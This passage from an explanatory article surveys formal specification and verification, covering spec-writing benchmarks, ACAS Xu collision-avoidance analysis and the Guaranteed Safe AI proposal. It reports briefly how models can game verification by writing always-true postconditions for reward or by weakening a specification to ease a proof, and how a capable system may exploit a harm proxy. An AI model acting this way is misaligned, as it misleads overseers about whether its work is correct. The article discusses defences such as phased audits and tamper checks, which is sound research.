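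These 535 successes are 7.79% of all attempts. Published results for the same problems are 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Opus 4.7. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the systems had different budgets and different chances to repair their work. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows how much lower a score can be when it includes the specification.

### How well models write specifications

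*Verus-SpecGym* tests specification writing separately. Its 581 tasks come from the programming competition site Codeforces. A model reads a problem in English and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The test environment turns both conditions into ordinary code and runs them on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong outputs. Some of the test cases come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs.

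The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models solved between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems they could program correctly. The test predates the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what models can now do.

One example asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. Positions start at 0, so in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 the first 20 is at position 1. A specification can go wrong in at least four ways:

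| Fault | Consequence in the example | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition forbids repeated numbers | It excludes the list above | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It allows 3, 2, 3 | A correct program can fail |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the right answer when the number is 24 | A correct program fails |
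| The postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for the number 20 | A program that returns the wrong match can pass |

The researchers found that models write specifications that omit important input conditions, accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. Omitting an input condition is usually less dangerous than adding an unnecessary one. Without the condition, the program has to work on more inputs, which makes the proof harder. An unnecessary condition makes the proof easier by excluding inputs that it should cover.

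The grading method also affects the scores. The measured success rate fell steadily as the test cases became more numerous and varied, and the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures found by running them.

Some benchmarks mislabel specifications. *DafnyCert* examines 3,910 Dafny methods from two collections that classify specifications as strong or weak. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input. Its tool checks this with a small program that calls the method twice with the same input. Dafny then tries to prove from the contract alone that the two results must be equal. To prove that a specification is weak, the tool uses surviving mutants.

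The new labels disagree with the original ones for 16.3% of the methods. In one collection, 70.2% of the single-method specifications labeled "strong" were weak. One of them is for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the correct answer is 462 when the only rung is at height 463 and the largest permitted step is 1.

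Researchers who use such labels to train or evaluate models may reward weak specifications by mistake. Even a correct "strong" label doesn't show that a specification matches what its owners want.

### Making weak specifications fail

Testing a postcondition on wrong outputs is a simple remedy. Suppose a model's specification for finding the largest element of a list requires only that the result is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, this postcondition accepts the correct answer, 7, but also 0. VeriContest's Post2Exe check turns the postcondition into an executable test and runs it on both correct and wrong outputs, so it would reject this specification. The check needs no proof, but somebody has to supply the wrong outputs, and it can't expose a missing requirement that none of them violates.

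Training can also discourage weak specifications. If a model earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts its specification, it can learn to write postconditions that are always true. SpecRL therefore adds a reward for completeness, which means ruling out behaviour that the program doesn't have. This completeness is measured against the program itself, so the reward suits only programs whose behaviour the owners trust.

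An agent that writes the specification, the program and the proof together can also make a difficult proof easier by weakening the specification. An audit in separate phases can prevent this. A reviewer first compares the specification with the requirements. The agent then writes the program and the proof against a fixed copy of the specification. At the end, a tool confirms that the specification is unchanged and that the proof contains no unproved assumptions. The same order would work for Verus and Dafny. DafnyCert's validator already performs checks like those in the last phase, including a search for signs of tampering.

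Better tools can help with the first phase. Succinct found most of the problems in its project only after building a tool for reviewing the formal statements. It recommends building one early. Claude wrote the proofs, but people still spent considerable time on the verification, which took one to two times as long as writing the research paper.

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls the wider task of translating what a user wants into specifications a computer can check "intent formalization". The amount of formality can vary with the risk. A few tests may be enough to clear up likely misunderstandings in a simple program, while critical software may need a complete specification. For some kinds of software, users could write in a specialised language from which a tool generates correct code.

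Lahiri regards checking the specification as the main difficulty, because only the user can say whether it is right. Tools should therefore use existing tests where they can and ask the user small, specific questions about the rest. For the stream-reading library, one such question is whether a program may read twice from the same stream. If the maintainers say yes, the theorem has to cover two reads, and trying to prove it will expose the bug.

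## Specifying safe behaviour for learned systems

The maintainers of a stream-reading library can say whether a program may read twice from the same stream, but nobody can say in the same way which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. According to the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024), people use machine learning because such tasks are difficult or impossible to program explicitly. Engineers instead collect examples with the right answers and adjust a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs match those answers. If they could write down the whole function they wanted, they would have a specification and often wouldn't need the network.

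A learned system's training examples are a partial specification, since they give the right output for only some inputs. If no example shows a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night, the specification doesn't cover that case. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the need for better tools to specify what the data must contain as a research gap.

### Robustness around a known input

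The usual substitute for a full specification is local robustness. For a network f and a particular input x, it requires

∀x′. ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photograph, this means that changing the brightness of every pixel by up to ε must not change the network's answer. Attackers can fool many networks with changes too small for people to see, so the property is worth having, and engineers can state it without defining a pedestrian.

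It can still forbid right answers and permit wrong ones. Suppose a network reads the distance to an obstacle and answers "brake" or "continue". The right answer is "brake" below 50 metres and "continue" otherwise, and ε is 1 metre.

| Input x | Network's answers within 1 metre of x | Robust at x? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.4 metres | "continue" from 50 metres up, "brake" below | no | yes |
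| 20 metres | "continue" throughout | yes | no |

Engineers cannot require robustness everywhere. If a network's answer must never change when a distance changes by a metre or less, the answer must be the same at every distance, because any two distances can be linked by such steps. Engineers therefore prove robustness only in regions around selected inputs, and the proofs don't cover the inputs between those regions. For images, each region is also a crude approximation of what looks the same to a person. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, which puts the picture outside the region, even though any driver could still read the sign.

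Engineers who know the physical situation can state a requirement closer to what they want, but they have to translate it into conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Slides from the Topos Institute give the example of a vehicle that must stay on the road as long as its sensor observations are valid. The network only turns one list of numbers into another, so the engineers need one function that converts sensor readings into the network's inputs and another that converts its outputs into changes in velocity. A mistake in either function changes the meaning of the proof.

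### ACAS Xu: the network and the aircraft

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones in the family that succeeds TCAS II, became a standard test case for verifying neural networks. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table, then saved space by training networks to approximate the table at about a thousandth of its size. Bak and Tran (2022) describe the resulting 45 small networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Each network has five possible outputs: turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

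Starting in 2017, researchers proved properties of the networks alone. One is that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Another is that it commands a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

In the benchmark version of the head-on property, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more, so the two would meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways, and Bak and Tran count anything under 500 feet as a near collision. No advice can keep the aircraft 500 feet apart if they are at the same altitude, though the property is still a sensible check for absurd advice.

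Bak and Tran instead analysed the networks and the aircraft together, as a loop in which each turn changes the next input. Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows advice exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all near collisions into small regions by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 regions.
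2. For each region, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on the rounded values, and keep only the cases in which they would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no cases remain, which proves the region unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (ten nautical miles), where an encounter begins.
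5. Replay any such encounter on the original networks without rounding. If they avoid the collision, use a finer grid and try again.

The first unsafe encounter usually appeared in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in it too. In one case a slow drone turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but they still collided. In another, the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are far apart as network inputs.

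The earlier properties covered only a single piece of advice, leaving out how the aircraft moves afterwards and what the system commands a second later. They also didn't require that the system never cause a collision that wouldn't otherwise have happened, which any pilot would insist on. The usual statistical evaluation doesn't include this requirement either. It compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system that prevents many and causes a few scores well.

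Some of these cases would also have been hard to find by random simulation. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about one near collision in every 88,000 random encounters. When the altitude difference was shrinking, they found about one in every 21 million.

The safety proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. It applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, not to the original networks, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. Somebody also has to decide which intruders a "never collide" requirement covers, because the drone cannot avoid a faster aircraft that manoeuvres to hit it.

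### Guaranteed safe AI

For ACAS Xu, harm is defined as a distance in feet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of analysis for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. The analysis uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The verifier's result can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

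In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is a formal K. The safety specification is closer to the requirement R than to S, because it concerns outcomes in the world and not just the machine's outputs. McCarthy's proof that aeroplanes land safely had the same form. The approach would therefore catch the ACAS Xu fault, but it needs a formal statement of harm, and that is much harder to write for a chatbot than for a drone. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to get one:

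| Approach | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Define harm for one use | Limit how dangerous a molecule designed by an automated laboratory may be | Does not carry over to general-purpose systems |
| Define harm in general | No action may cause a person to be harmed | Needs formal definitions of "cause" and "harm", and people dispute the borderline cases |
| Learn it from data on human preferences | Infer a reward function that fits people's choices | Different functions fit the same data, and people usually can't read the one that was learned |
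| Demand more than safety needs | The system must have no incentive to influence the outside world | May rule out useful behaviour too |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Level 4 combines logic with learned components that tie words such as "person" to physical states, and these components bring back the problem of specifying a network.

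A small omission from a specification matters more for a learned system than for ordinary software. An easily measured proxy for harm may match people's judgement well in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. The synthesised robot that trapped its neighbour in a corner exploited its specification in this way, even in a small maze. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. This limits how hard the system optimises, but it doesn't add a requirement that the specification left out.

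One response to the difficulty of specifying safe behaviour is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that better AI will help to write it, for instance by finding cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Comparing the candidates won't reveal a harm that both omit.

### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on K. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Engineers have known this for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss it.

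Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hardest for effects nobody thought of. Boeing's engineers would presumably have assigned a low probability of error to their assumption about pilots.

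Human behaviour is especially hard to capture in a world model. The proposal is to specify a range of things people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and to require the system to be safe for all of them. This removes the need for an accurate model of human psychology. As with ACAS Xu's intruders, though, the requirement is impossible to meet if the range is too wide, and it misses behaviour that causes accidents if the range is too narrow.

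They also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because a system can do great damage with one plan that works, while a verifier has to model every relevant effect. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can check them.

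In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and wants engineers to design systems so that adversaries "in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria", such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. He also predicted that AI would soon make such proofs fast and cheap. The proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in late 2026 support this prediction for software. People must still specify the class of adversaries and the safety criteria, and seL4's confidentiality proof, for example, did not cover attackers who use timing.

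The dispute is sharper over biology. One of the proposal's near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It is easy to specify that the machine must refuse every sequence on a list, but a slightly altered sequence may be just as dangerous and not be on the list. Specifying that it must refuse anything harmful requires a theory of what makes DNA harmful. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says one such biological proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

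Supporters say opaque networks can be verified by extracting the algorithms they learn. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network trained to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm and rewrote it in Python, and the researchers then used Dafny to prove that it adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. This is a real advance in robustness, but addition has a complete specification that everybody accepts. An algorithm extracted from a pedestrian detector would be easier to read than the network, but there would still be no formula to check it against.

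### The programme in 2026

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funder ARIA. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, included a language for world models and specifications. It also included six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

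The plan also included funding a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed. ARIA cancelled that phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's money, based on the last four or five leading models. The programme focused on the mathematical tools instead.

Nora Ammann has since taken over, and ARIA has announced a shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* divides the programme into two halves, one developing theory and infrastructure and the other applying existing methods to real problems. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' targets range from the code on Android devices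 to systems that contain AI agents.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It calls for proofs that an agent can reach only approved systems and cannot exceed limits on copying data out of those systems, but acknowledges that proofs can cover only what people can formally define. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a RAND report on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

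These goals are easier to specify than harm because they concern the ordinary software around a learned system. One example is Keystone, a project funded through ARIA's 2026 call and described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). Researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. This software takes shortcuts to save time and memory, and a fault could let one customer's data reach another who shares the processor. The proof would show that the fast version computes the same function as a simple mathematical description of the model. That description includes the trained weights as they are, so if the model gives dangerous advice, the verified software will deliver it.
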